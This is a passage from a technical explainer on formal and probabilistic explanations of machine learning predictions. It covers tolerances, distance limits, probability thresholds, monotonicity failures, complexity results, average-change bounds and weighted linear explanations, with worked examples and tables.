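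These bounds are very loose if every feature can vary at once. *FAME* tightens them by limiting how many features can vary, frees a group no larger than that limit, and recalculates. The remaining features get individual checks, and *VeriX+* can then remove any that are still unnecessary. The table compares average explanation sizes and times for four image classifiers:

| Network | *VeriX+* alone | *FAME* alone | *FAME*, then *VeriX+* |
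|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

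*FAME* alone is faster than *VeriX+* on all four networks, and its explanations are shorter on three. They are longer on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. An incomplete method can find shorter explanations than an exact one because *VeriX+* looks only for a subset-minimal explanation, and a different order of removal can lead to a shorter one.

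These networks are small, and the fully connected ones have just two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on images of 1,024 pixels, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. *FAME* freed only 5.5 pixels on average with a single set of bounds, but 476 after repeated tightening, which took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports only 241 for the complete procedure, although the extra step in that procedure should only free more pixels. Either way, more than half of the pixels stay fixed on average, and nobody knows how many of those are necessary.

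*FAME* tests its method only on classification and mentions regression as a possible extension. The method should carry over easily, by bounding how far the output can rise or fall instead of the predicted class's lead over each other class. Network size is the harder problem because, as Refaeli and colleagues point out, verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art neural networks.

### Distance and tolerance are separate choices

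A distance limit restricts which inputs the certificate covers, while a tolerance determines which outputs count as unchanged. Either can shorten an explanation, but they give different guarantees.

Suppose f(x) = 10x₁ + x₂, both features range from 0 to 1, and v = (0.5, 0.5). At a tolerance of 1 with no distance limit, feature 1 has to stay fixed, because it can change the output by 5. There are two ways to make the empty set an explanation:

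- If each feature can move by at most 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.55. The tolerance of 1 is enough, but the certificate doesn't cover an input such as (0.9, 0.5), where the output is 4 higher.
- If we raise the tolerance to 6 and set no distance limit, the certificate covers every input, but it allows the output to change by up to 6.

Raising the tolerance can only add weak abductive explanations, while raising the distance limit can only remove them, because each explanation must then hold for more inputs. Izza and colleagues prove the result for distance, although they introduce it by wrongly suggesting that the number of these explanations grows with distance. They also show that monotonicity and hitting-set duality still hold under a distance limit.

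The distance limit can greatly affect the size of explanations. On a heart disease dataset, Refaeli and colleagues first allowed changes of up to 0.1 in the rescaled features, and explanations from their stricter test contained 29% of the features on average. When they let each continuous feature vary over its full range in the training data, the average rose to 61%.

| Method | Inputs covered in the experiments | Outputs that count as unchanged in the experiments |
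|---|---|---|
| Audemard and colleagues | the whole slice | within an interval around f(v) |
| Refaeli and colleagues | the slice near v, and the full training range for one dataset | same class |
| Wu and colleagues | the slice near v | same class, or within a tolerance |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | the slice near v | same class |

Of these methods, only the one for boosted trees has been tested with a tolerance and no distance limit. The neural network results for regression guarantee a similar output only for inputs near v, so their short explanations may fail when the free features move further from v.

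## Which guarantees are lost when only most outputs must be similar?

To allow some exceptions instead of certifying every input, we can choose a probability threshold τ and accept any set of features whose probability of similarity reaches it:

- S is a weak abductive explanation at threshold τ if E[σ | S] ≥ τ.
- S is a weak contrastive explanation at threshold τ if E[σ | F \ S] < τ.

Without the word "weak", S must also be subset-minimal. Setting τ to 1 gives the definitions of Létoffé and colleagues again.

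Most of this work concerns classifiers, where "similar" means "same class". Most papers use δ for the threshold, the minimum share of outputs that must be similar. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of features that reaches this threshold "δ-relevant", and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* calls it a "δ-sufficient reason".

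Explanations can be shorter when only most outputs must be similar. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a decision tree with three features whose exact abductive explanation is {1, 3}. Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them still get the same class, so {3} is enough at a threshold of 0.93.

### What a threshold promises

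The condition limits the share of dissimilar outputs in the slice to 1 − τ. With a tolerance of 250 dollars and a threshold τ of 0.95, at least 95% of the applicants in the slice, weighted by probability, get a loan within 250 dollars of the original prediction.

Requiring only most outputs to be similar puts no limit on how far the other outputs lie from f(v). The remaining 5% might get 251 dollars less, or nothing at all, and E[σ | S] would be the same in both cases, because σ records only whether an output is similar. Limiting the average change is a separate condition.

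The exceptions may also be concentrated in one group. If a group makes up a share p of the slice, up to (1 − τ)/p of its outputs can be dissimilar. At a threshold of τ = 0.95, that is 10% for a group that makes up half the slice and 100% for one that makes up a twentieth. An applicant in the smaller group could match the explanation exactly and still have no assurance of a similar loan.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a related inequality to limit how reliably any explanation can preserve the prediction. Suppose the trivial explanation, which repeats the whole instance, applies to a share c of all inputs and preserves the prediction with probability m. Then no explanation preserves it with probability above 1 − c(1 − m). If repeating the instance determines the output, m is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The bound matters when "fixed" features can still vary slightly,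 as in *The Explanation Game*. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.9, for example, no set of features can reach a threshold above 0.98.

A threshold can also be so low that an explanation doesn't have to fix any features. If a lender rejects 96% of all applicants, the empty set explains every rejection at a threshold of 0.95. This is correct about frequencies, but it doesn't distinguish one rejected applicant from another. The threshold therefore has to be higher than the probability that the output is similar when no features are fixed.

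### Three features, all or none

Suppose a regression model has three yes/no features and all eight inputs are equally likely. For the input v, the output f(v) is 10. Changing any one feature of v gives 12, and changing two or three gives 10.5. With a tolerance of 1, only the three outputs of 12 are dissimilar to f(v).

| Features fixed | Similar outputs in the slice | E[σ \| S] | Accepted at τ = 0.6? |
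|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 | yes |
| any one | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | no |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | no |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 | yes |

The condition is not monotone, because the empty set meets it and larger sets don't. Fixing one feature removes four inputs from the slice, and three of those four have similar outputs, so exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives a three-feature decision tree with the same pattern, in which the full set and the empty set reach 5/8 but no set of two features does.

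Several results that depend on monotonicity fail in this model:

- **Deletion.** Dropping any one of the three features leaves a probability of 1/2, so the procedure returns all three, although none is needed.
- **Testing minimality.** Checking the sets with one feature removed is no longer enough, and we may have to check every proper subset.
- **Hitting-set duality.** The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}, and their only minimal hitting set is {1, 2, 3}. But the only abductive explanation is the empty set, which hits none of them.
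- **Relevance.** No feature occurs in an abductive explanation, so none is relevant, yet every feature is a contrastive explanation on its own.

The deletion procedure for contrastive explanations can't start from the full set of features here, because freeing all three makes the output dissimilar in only 3/8 of cases, and a threshold of 0.6 requires more than 2/5. Freeing just one feature makes the output dissimilar in half of cases, which is enough.

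The complement rule still holds because it follows directly from the two definitions. E[σ | F \ S] is either at least τ or below it, so S is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when F \ S is not a weak abductive one.

This depends on using the same threshold for both kinds of explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* instead calls S contrastive if the output changes with at least a chosen probability q, so E[σ | F \ S] is at most 1 − q. With q = 0.6, the three-feature model has no contrastive explanation, because the output is never dissimilar in more than half the cases. The paper says that setting the threshold to 1 recovers the original definitions. This is correct for abductive explanations but not for contrastive ones, which originally required only one dissimilar output, while a threshold of 1 requires every output in the slice to be dissimilar.

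Raising the tolerance δ still never disqualifies a weak abductive explanation, and raising the threshold τ never creates one. However, the smallest explanation can change abruptly as τ increases. In the three-feature model, it contains no features for any τ up to 5/8 and all three for any higher τ.

### Minimal one feature at a time

Testing every subset takes a lot of computation, so Izza, Huang and colleagues settle for *locally minimal* explanations, which stop being explanations if we remove any single feature. In the three-feature model, both the full set and the empty set are locally minimal, but only the empty set is subset-minimal. When the condition is monotone, the two kinds of minimality coincide.

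They find such sets with the deletion procedure, in a single pass over the features, but one pass is not always enough. Suppose there are two yes/no features, v = (1, 1), all four inputs are equally likely, and only (0, 1) has a dissimilar output. At a threshold of 0.7, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Try to drop feature 1. With only feature 2 fixed, the probability of similarity is 1/2, so keep feature 1.
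2. Try to drop feature 2. With only feature 1 fixed, the probability is 1, so drop feature 2.

The result is {1}. But with nothing fixed the probability is 3/4, so we could drop feature 1 as well. The first check failed only because feature 2 was still fixed. To guarantee local minimality, we have to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. With 20 features, this takes up to 210 checks instead of 20.

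Even without local minimality, the procedure's result always reaches the threshold and contains at least one subset-minimal explanation. The procedure can also start from an exact abductive explanation. Izza and colleagues say that an exact abductive explanation is already subset-minimal at the lower threshold, but their own example contradicts this, because the exact explanation {1, 3} contains {3}, which also reaches that threshold. They also mention using hitting-set duality to list explanations, but for the three-feature model this would give {1, 2, 3} and miss the empty set.

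Locally minimal explanations are usually subset-minimal in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites earlier experiments on decision trees in which this held in 99.8% of cases. The three-feature model shows what can happen in the remaining cases, which seem to be rare in trained decision trees. In the paper's own experiments on binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values, allowing exceptions shortened explanations by one to two thirds.

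Anchors, a popular method for explaining black-box classifiers, searches for a short rule by expanding it until it reaches a chosen threshold. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* points out that reaching the threshold is trivial, because a rule that includes every feature always does. Keeping the rule short is harder, and the greedy search in Anchors guarantees nothing about the rule's length.

### How hard are these explanations to find?

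Theoretical results depend on the model, the kind of minimality and whether the threshold is part of the problem. All results in the table are for classifiers with d independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fifth row comes from *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023).

| Model | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuit | decide whether some set of at most k features reaches τ | NP^PP-complete for any τ from 1/2 up to but not including 1 | Wäldchen and colleagues |
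| Boolean circuit | get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1 | no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP | Wäldchen and colleagues |
| decision tree | find a smallest explanation | no polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed τ unless P = NP | *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* |
| decision tree | find a subset-minimal explanation, with τ as part of the input | no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP | *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* |
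| decision tree | tell very small explanations from very large ones | no polynomial-time algorithm unless logical satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial one | Kozachinskiy |
| linear classifier | find the exact size of a smallest explanation | no polynomial-time algorithm unless counting problems are easy | *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* |
| linear classifier | find a smallest explanation for some threshold within ε of τ | polynomial time, with a small chance of failure | *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* |

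These results also matter for regression, because a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 can be treated as a regression model with a tolerance of 1/2. The problems are therefore at least as hard for any family of regression models that includes these classifiers.

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT operations, and neural networks can represent any such circuit. The class NP^PP combines the difficulty of searching through sets of features with that of deciding, for each set, whether at least a share τ of its slice is similar, which amounts to counting inputs. When τ is exactly 1, the second step is easier because a single input with a dissimilar output rules the set out.

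Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version of the problem that doesn't require a correct answer for sets whose probability is just below the threshold. Sampling can then replace exact counting, but finding a small explanation remains hard. Listing all d features gives an explanation at most d times as large as the smallest one, and no efficient algorithm does substantially better on every circuit.

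Their proof builds a circuit from a logical formula that may have no solution. The circuit returns 1 if its first group of features encodes a solution or if every feature in a long extra block is 1. In the instance v, every feature is 1. Each variable of the formula corresponds to several features and counts as true only if all of them are 1. The variable is therefore true if those features are fixed at 1 and almost certainly false if they are left free.

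If the formula has a solution, fixing a small set of features therefore makes the output 1 with high probability. If it has none, reaching the threshold requires fixing nearly the whole block. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart could determine whether the formula has a solution.

For a decision tree, the probability itself is easy to calculate. Izza, Huang and colleagues count the inputs in the slice that reach each leaf by multiplying together the numbers of values its path allows for the free features. They then add up the counts for the leaves that predict the original class and divide by the size of the slice. This works for a regression tree too, since we can relabel each leaf as similar or dissimilar to get a decision tree for σ.

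Finding a subset-minimal explanation is easy at a threshold of 1 but hard in general, because checking the sets with one feature removed may not be enough. The hardness proof in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* uses the problem of deciding whether some smaller set does at least as well as the current one. The paper leaves open whether subset-minimal explanations are hard to find at any fixed threshold.

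Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Kozachinskiy's theorem concerns the limit of many features, but an example with a million features shows the scale. In one kind of tree, three features are enough to preserve the output with 90% probability, while in the other kind, no set of 999,996 or fewer features preserves it with even 10% probability. Under the assumption in the table, no efficient algorithm can always tell the two kinds apart.

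The problem is easier for some trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an efficient algorithm for trees whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree, so each branch can be analysed almost separately. The problem is also easy for trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. For the general problem, the paper gives a translation into logical constraints, which solvers can handle for some practical trees.

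### Linear models are easier, until the tolerance has two sides

For a linear classifier, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* scores each feature of v by the size of its weight, with a plus sign if the feature supports the predicted class and a minus sign if it works against it. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best explanation with k features consists of the k features with the highest scores.

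In the paper's example, the model returns 1 if 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ is at least 5, and v = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features fixed | Probability of the same class |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, {1, 3} is a smallest explanation. The condition still isn't monotone, since fixing feature 2 as well as feature 1 lowers the probability from 1/2 to 3/8. But every locally minimal explanation of a linear classifier is subset-minimal. Suppose a locally minimal set S contained a smaller set T that qualified:

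- If S contains a feature outside T that works against the class, dropping that feature from S can't lower the probability. S would then not be locally minimal.
- If all the extra features support the class, adding all but one of them to T can't lower the probability. The result is S with one feature removed, so again S would not be locally minimal.

Calculating the probability exactly is still hard, but this matters only when a probability is extremely close to the threshold. The algorithm therefore picks a threshold at random between τ − ε and τ + ε. It then uses binary search to find how many of the highest-scoring features are needed, and estimates each probability by sampling.

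A user who needs at least τ can aim slightly higher, at thresholds from τ to τ + ε. A user who cares more about length can aim slightly lower and get an explanation no longer than the smallest one at τ. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of features, and also with 1/ε² and the square of the required reliability. The paper describes a case with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure as already requiring a lot of computation.

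A small increase in the threshold can make the smallest explanation much longer. For any threshold and any increase ε that keeps it at or below 1, the paper constructs linear models whose smallest explanation grows by a factor of nearly the square root of d.

These results also hold for linear regression if only a fall in the output, or only a rise, counts as a change, because the test σ is then a linear classifier. They can fail with a two-sided tolerance, because a feature that raises the output may either push it outside the tolerated range or offset a fall.

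For example, let f(x) = 11x₁ + 11x₂ + 11x₃ − 13x₄ − 13x₅. All five features are 0 in v, so f(v) = 0, and the tolerance is 10. Changing any one feature moves the output by 11 or 13, so fixing any four features gives a probability of 1/2. With nothing fixed, 17 of the 32 inputs have similar outputs:

| Positive features switched on | Negative features switched on | Output | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
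| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The empty set qualifies at a threshold of 0.53, since 17/32 is slightly higher. The full set also qualifies, but no set of four features does. The full set is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal, which can't happen for a linear classifier.

### Averaging over every instance

*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that monotonicity holds again for classifiers if we average the probability of similarity over instances. This average is the chance that an instance x, drawn from the distribution, gets the same class as a second input drawn to agree with x on a set of features S. S is a global explanation if this average is at least τ.

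To see why the average can't fall when we fix another feature, consider one slice. If its classes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent draws from it get the same class with probability p₁² + p₂² + … Fixing another feature splits the slice into parts, and the average of the squares over the parts is at least the square of the average. For two classes and two parts with shares P₀ and P₁, the increase is:

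2P₀P₁(g₁ − g₀)²

Here g₀ and g₁ are the probabilities of the first class in the two parts. The increase is zero if g₀ = g₁ and positive otherwise. The proof works for any distribution, even if the features are dependent.

The three-feature model illustrates the difference if we treat its similar and dissimilar outputs as two classes:

| Features fixed | Probability for v | Average over all instances |
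|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| any one | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| any two | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The probability for v falls and then rises, while the average only rises. For v, fixing feature 1 removes the part of the slice where most outputs are similar. The average also includes the instances in that part, and for them fixing feature 1 usually raises the probability.

The deletion procedure therefore finds a subset-minimal global explanation. (As printed, the paper's algorithm stops as soon as one feature can't be removed. It should stop when none can, as the accompanying text says.) The procedure runs in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the distribution is a finite dataset, it also runs in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time. With such a dataset, finding a subset-minimal explanation of one prediction remains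 hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, unless P = NP.

In the table, each extra feature adds more than the previous one, with increases of 1/32, 2/32 and 12/32. The paper proves that the increases never shrink when the features are independent. For global contrastive explanations the pattern reverses, so the first features freed contribute most. This suits a greedy algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step. When the features are independent and the dataset has a fixed size, the greedy result is larger than the smallest contrastive explanation by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the dataset's size.

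A global explanation, however, identifies features that usually determine the model's output across the whole distribution, so it may fail for a particular applicant who asks why the lender rejected them.

### A tolerance can break the average too

The proof requires classes, but outputs that are similar within a tolerance don't form them. The problem can arise even in a model with two yes/no features, b and c, where all four inputs are equally likely and the tolerance is 1.

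| b | c | Output | Inputs with similar outputs, nothing fixed | Inputs with similar outputs, b fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The average probability of similarity is 7/8 with nothing fixed and 3/4 with b fixed. At a threshold of 0.8, the empty set is therefore a global explanation but {b} is not, so the condition isn't monotone even after averaging over every instance.

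When no features are fixed, the two inputs with output 1 count as similar to every instance with output 0 or 2, which raises the share of inputs similar to that instance. Fixing b separates these two inputs from the rest and leaves outputs 0 and 2 together in a slice where half of all pairs are dissimilar. The sum of squares no longer gives the probability that two draws are similar, because it counts only pairs in the same class.

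This also affects the deletion procedure. If it tries to drop c first, it keeps c, because {b} reaches only 3/4. It then drops b, because fixing c alone gives an average of 1. A single pass therefore returns {c}, although the empty set also qualifies.

With a tolerance below 1, the outputs 0, 1 and 2 behave as three separate classes. Fixing b then raises the average from 3/8 with nothing fixed to 3/4, as the theorem requires. Dividing the outputs of any regression model into fixed ranges restores monotonicity in the same way, but brings back the problems near class boundaries.

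## What if the average change in output is limited instead?

Unlike a probability threshold, a limit on the average change takes into account how far the outputs are from f(v). Suppose the model predicts a loan of 2,000 dollars, and 95% of the applicants in a slice get exactly that. If the other 5% get 1,700 dollars, the average change is 15 dollars. If they get nothing, the average change is 100 dollars.

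A limit on the average change can miss large changes that affect only a few applicants. If every applicant in another slice gets 1,800 dollars, all the outputs are similar at a tolerance of 250 dollars, but the average change is 200 dollars. A limit of 100 dollars on the average would reject this slice and accept the one in which 5% of applicants get nothing.

### Three meanings of "similar in expectation"

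"Similar in expectation" can refer to any of these quantities:

- the share of similar outputs, E[σ | S]
- the average size of the change, E[|f(x) − f(v)| | S], or the mean squared change, E[(f(x) − f(v))² | S]
- the distance between the average output and f(v)

They can differ a lot, even in the four-input model of Létoffé and colleagues, where f(v) = 1 and the outputs are −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1. The table uses a tolerance δ of 1/4.

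| Features fixed | Share of similar outputs | Average size of the change | Mean squared change | Distance from average output to f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When no features are fixed, one output is 1.5 below f(v) and another is 0.5 above it. These changes partly cancel, so the average output is closer to f(v) than half the outputs are. Changes can also cancel completely. If half the applicants get 1,000 dollars and half get 3,000, the average is 2,000, although every applicant's amount differs from that by 1,000.

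Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, use a standard identity that shows what the average output leaves out:

mean squared change = (distance from average output to f(v))² + variance of the outputs

With nothing fixed, this gives 5/8 = 1/16 + 9/16. A test of the average output depends only on the first term, a tenth of the total. A limit on the mean squared change also limits the distance from the average output to f(v), but the reverse isn't true.

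*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) nevertheless uses the average output. It calls a set S sufficient if the average output with S fixed is within a chosen limit of f(v), and "super sufficient" if every set containing S is also sufficient. Super sufficiency matters because changes that cancel in the average may no longer cancel once another feature is fixed. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 3x₂ and v = (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely, the average output equals f(v) when nothing is fixed but is 1.5 away when either feature is fixed. If the limit is below 1.5, the empty set is therefore sufficient but not super sufficient. Super sufficiency doesn't help in the four-input model, where all four sets are sufficient at a limit of 1/4.

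The paper's counterpart to a contrastive explanation is a "necessary" set. Freeing its features must bring the average output close to the baseline, which is the average with nothing fixed, rather than make the output dissimilar. In the four-input model, freeing feature 1 alone raises the average output to 1.25, while the baseline is 0.75. Feature 1 is therefore not a necessary set at a limit of 1/8, although it is a contrastive explanation at a tolerance of 1/8.

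One part of hitting-set duality still holds. If the limit is less than half the distance from f(v) to the baseline, every super sufficient set shares a feature with every necessary set. If two such sets shared no feature, we could free the necessary set while keeping the super sufficient one fixed. The average output would then have to be within the limit of both f(v) and the baseline, which is impossible because they are more than twice the limit apart.

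### Converting an average into a share

A limit on the size of the change also limits the share of dissimilar outputs. Each dissimilar output differs from f(v) by more than δ, so it adds more than δ² to the total before we average. This is Markov's inequality applied to the squared change:

share of dissimilar outputs ≤ mean squared change ÷ δ²

The same argument without squaring gives the average size of the change divided by δ. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller one. At a tolerance of 250 dollars:

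| Outputs in the slice | Bound from the average size | Bound from the mean square | Actual share of dissimilar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 dollars too low | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 95% unchanged, 5% get nothing instead of 2,000 dollars | 40% | 320%, so no information | 5% |

Squaring helps when the changes are small compared with the tolerance, and hurts when a few are very large.

To guarantee that at least 95% of outputs change by no more than 250 dollars, the mean squared change can be at most 0.05 × 250² = 3,125, a root-mean-square change of about 56 dollars. A looser limit would not guarantee this in general, because if slightly less than 95% of outputs are unchanged and the rest change by just over 250 dollars, the mean squared change is barely above 3,125.

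The reverse conversion requires a limit on how far the outputs can move. If at least a share τ of the outputs is similar, and no output in the slice differs from f(v) by more than the largest deviation d(S), then, as long as d(S) is at least δ:

mean squared change ≤ τδ² + (1 − τ)d(S)²

The boosted loan model from earlier predicts 2,000 dollars for its applicant, and its outputs always lie between −100 and 2,500 dollars, so no output is more than 2,100 dollars from that prediction. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 250, the mean squared change is at most 279,875, or a root-mean-square change of about 529 dollars. If a solver shows that no output in the slice is more than 500 dollars from the prediction, this limit falls to about 268 dollars. If the outputs had no limit, a single rare output could make the average arbitrarily large.

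The distance from the average output to f(v) cannot be converted this way. In the example with loans of 1,000 and 3,000 dollars, this distance is 0 even though every output is dissimilar.

For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, the squared change is 1 if the class changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean squared change equals the share of dissimilar outputs. A limit on this mean is therefore not monotone in general, just like a probability threshold, and finding a smallest explanation is at least as hard as it is with such a threshold.

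### Explanation as compression

Macdonald and colleagues borrow their terms from lossy data compression, which accepts some error to get a shorter description. The "rate" is the number of fixed features, and the "distortion" is half the mean squared change in output. For a given limit on distortion, the best explanation is a smallest set of fixed features that stays within the limit. For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, a distortion of at most 0.05 means that at least 90% of outputs stay the same.

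Their abstract describes a different test, in which the *expected* score must stay nearly constant when the remaining features vary at random. Their definition is stricter because it also counts the variance.

Searching all sets of pixels is impractical, so their method gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1. A pixel with a score of 0.8 becomes a mixture of 80% of its original value and 20% of a random one. The method then minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the total score. It estimates the mean and variance of the output by treating the values in each layer of the network as normally distributed. This makes the calculation fast, but the true distortion may be higher than the estimate.

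To compare their scores with those of other methods, including LIME, they started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of importance. With their scores, the distortion fell fastest on handwritten digits. It also fell fastest at first on colour photographs, but wasn't the lowest at every stage. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model and tests it on images, audio and simulations of urban environments. According to *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later versions also use random values closer to real data.

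### Maximising the average prediction

The average output is more useful when only a fall in output matters. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, 2021) consider a classifier that outputs a probability and predicts "yes" if that probability is at least a cut-off T. To explain a "yes", they look for the set of at most k features that makes the average probability as high as possible. The average doesn't have to be close to f(v), so a set is never penalized for a rise.

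In this one-sided case, the average does limit the share of changed decisions. Let U be an upper limit on the outputs in the slice. Outputs that lead to "no" are below T, and the others are at most U, so:

share of "yes" decisions ≥ (average output − T) ÷ (U − T)

With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an average of 0.9 guarantees that at least 80% of the decisions are the same, while an average of 0.55 guarantees only that at least 10% are. High outputs can still offset low ones, but the upper limit restricts by how much.

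Wang and colleagues prefer the average partly because the share of unchanged decisions is hard to calculate. Calculating it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. The average is easy to calculate for several combinations of model and distribution, including decision trees with the distributions they use. It also reflects the model's confidence, whereas the share counts a probability barely above T the same as one of 0.99.

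Their search starts with no features and adds one at a time, keeping several of the best sets at each step. They compared it with Anchors on images of handwritten threes and fives. The target for Anchors was to keep 95% of decisions unchanged, but it kept only 66% unchanged on average. Sets of the same size chosen by average prediction kept 86% unchanged, and ten pixels were enough for 99%. On income data with 11 features, the smallest exact explanations had 4.3 features on average, while two features chosen by average prediction kept 95% of decisions unchanged. Anchors did about as well as their method on these data.

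### Explanations with weights

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) limits the mean squared change but replaces the feature set with a short weighted sum. It also covers classifiers, whereas an earlier version, *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025), covered only regression.

Each feature is +1 for yes or −1 for no, and outputs lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w whose weighted sum for the instance equals f(v). At most k of the weights, counting any constant term, can be nonzero. The loss is a quarter of the squared difference between two outputs, so that the opposite classes −1 and +1 have a loss of 1.

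In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The applicant's debts are at most 30% of income, but the credit history is shorter than ten years. A feature set could only list these two facts. The linear explanation also shows that the low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and the short credit history +11, for a total of 8.

The explanation covers every input with the same weighted sum as v. This always includes the slice of the features with nonzero weights, and sometimes includes other inputs. For example, if the weights are 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 0 for v = (1, −1, 1) and also for (−1, 1, 1), which differs from v on both weighted features. Here the explanation fixes the weighted sum without fixing each weighted feature. If no other combination of the weighted features' values gives the same sum, as in the interest-rate example, the explanation covers exactly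 the slice.

Koriche and colleagues judge an explanation by its *relevance error*, the average loss between f(x) and f(v) over the inputs it covers. For classifiers, this is the share of covered inputs that get a different class. Relevance error has no separate tolerance because every change in output counts in proportion to its square.

The relevance error doesn't measure whether the weights are right, though. Suppose the interest-rate explanation instead had the low debt ratio *adding* 1 point and the short credit history adding 7. The relevance error would be the same, because the total would still be 8 and the explanation would cover the same inputs. But the applicant would read that a low debt ratio raises the interest rate instead of lowering it.

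Finding an explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. This doesn't follow directly from the result for feature sets, because inputs outside the slice could be the reason a linear explanation has low error. The proof prevents this by replacing certain features with groups of k + 1 new ones, where all that matters is each group's parity (whether an odd or even number of its features are "yes"). Fixing at most k of the new features gives no information about the parity, so using them doesn't lower an explanation's error.

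### Fidelity as a substitute for relevance

The practical methods instead minimise the *fidelity error*, which is the average loss between the weighted sum and f(x) over all inputs near v, not just the covered ones. This error does depend on the weights, and it is easy to estimate by sampling.

"Near" depends on a concentration parameter κ (σ in the paper). Each feature independently keeps its value from v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κ)). The main theorem is then:

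relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−κ))^k × fidelity error

An explanation that reproduces f(v) has the sum f(v) for every input it covers, so the two losses are the same on those inputs. Other inputs can only add to the fidelity error, so if the covered inputs have probability p, the fidelity error is at least p times the relevance error. The probability p is at least the probability that k features all keep their values, which is (1 + e^(−κ))^(−k).

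| Concentration κ | Chance that a feature changes | Factor for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

A higher κ tightens the bound but covers a smaller neighbourhood of v.

The bound guarantees that a low fidelity error gives a low relevance error, but an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit poorly elsewhere. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, with v = (1, 1) and κ = 0, and compare two explanations, each with two weights of 1/2. The first uses features 1 and 2, and the second uses the constant term and feature 1. Both have a fidelity error of 0.375. But fixing features 1 and 2 determines the output, so the first has a relevance error of 0, while the second leaves feature 2 free and has a relevance error of 0.5. Minimising fidelity error therefore gives no reason to prefer the better explanation. Koriche and colleagues suggest adding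 products of features to the sum, which would represent this model exactly.

### Two ways to find the weights

Both algorithms sample inputs near v, run the model on them and look for weights with a low average loss on the sample.

The first uses mixed-integer programming. A 0-or-1 variable for each feature controls whether its weight can differ from zero, and at most k of these variables can be 1. Other constraints make the weighted sum for v equal f(v) and keep each weight between −1 and 1. If the solver finishes, it has found the best explanation for that sample.

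The second, iterative hard thresholding, is faster but approximate. It starts by putting the whole prediction on the constant term, then repeats two steps:

1. Adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.
2. Replace the result with the closest list of weights that has at most k nonzero entries and reproduces f(v).

The second step has an exact and fast solution, so every intermediate result is a valid explanation.

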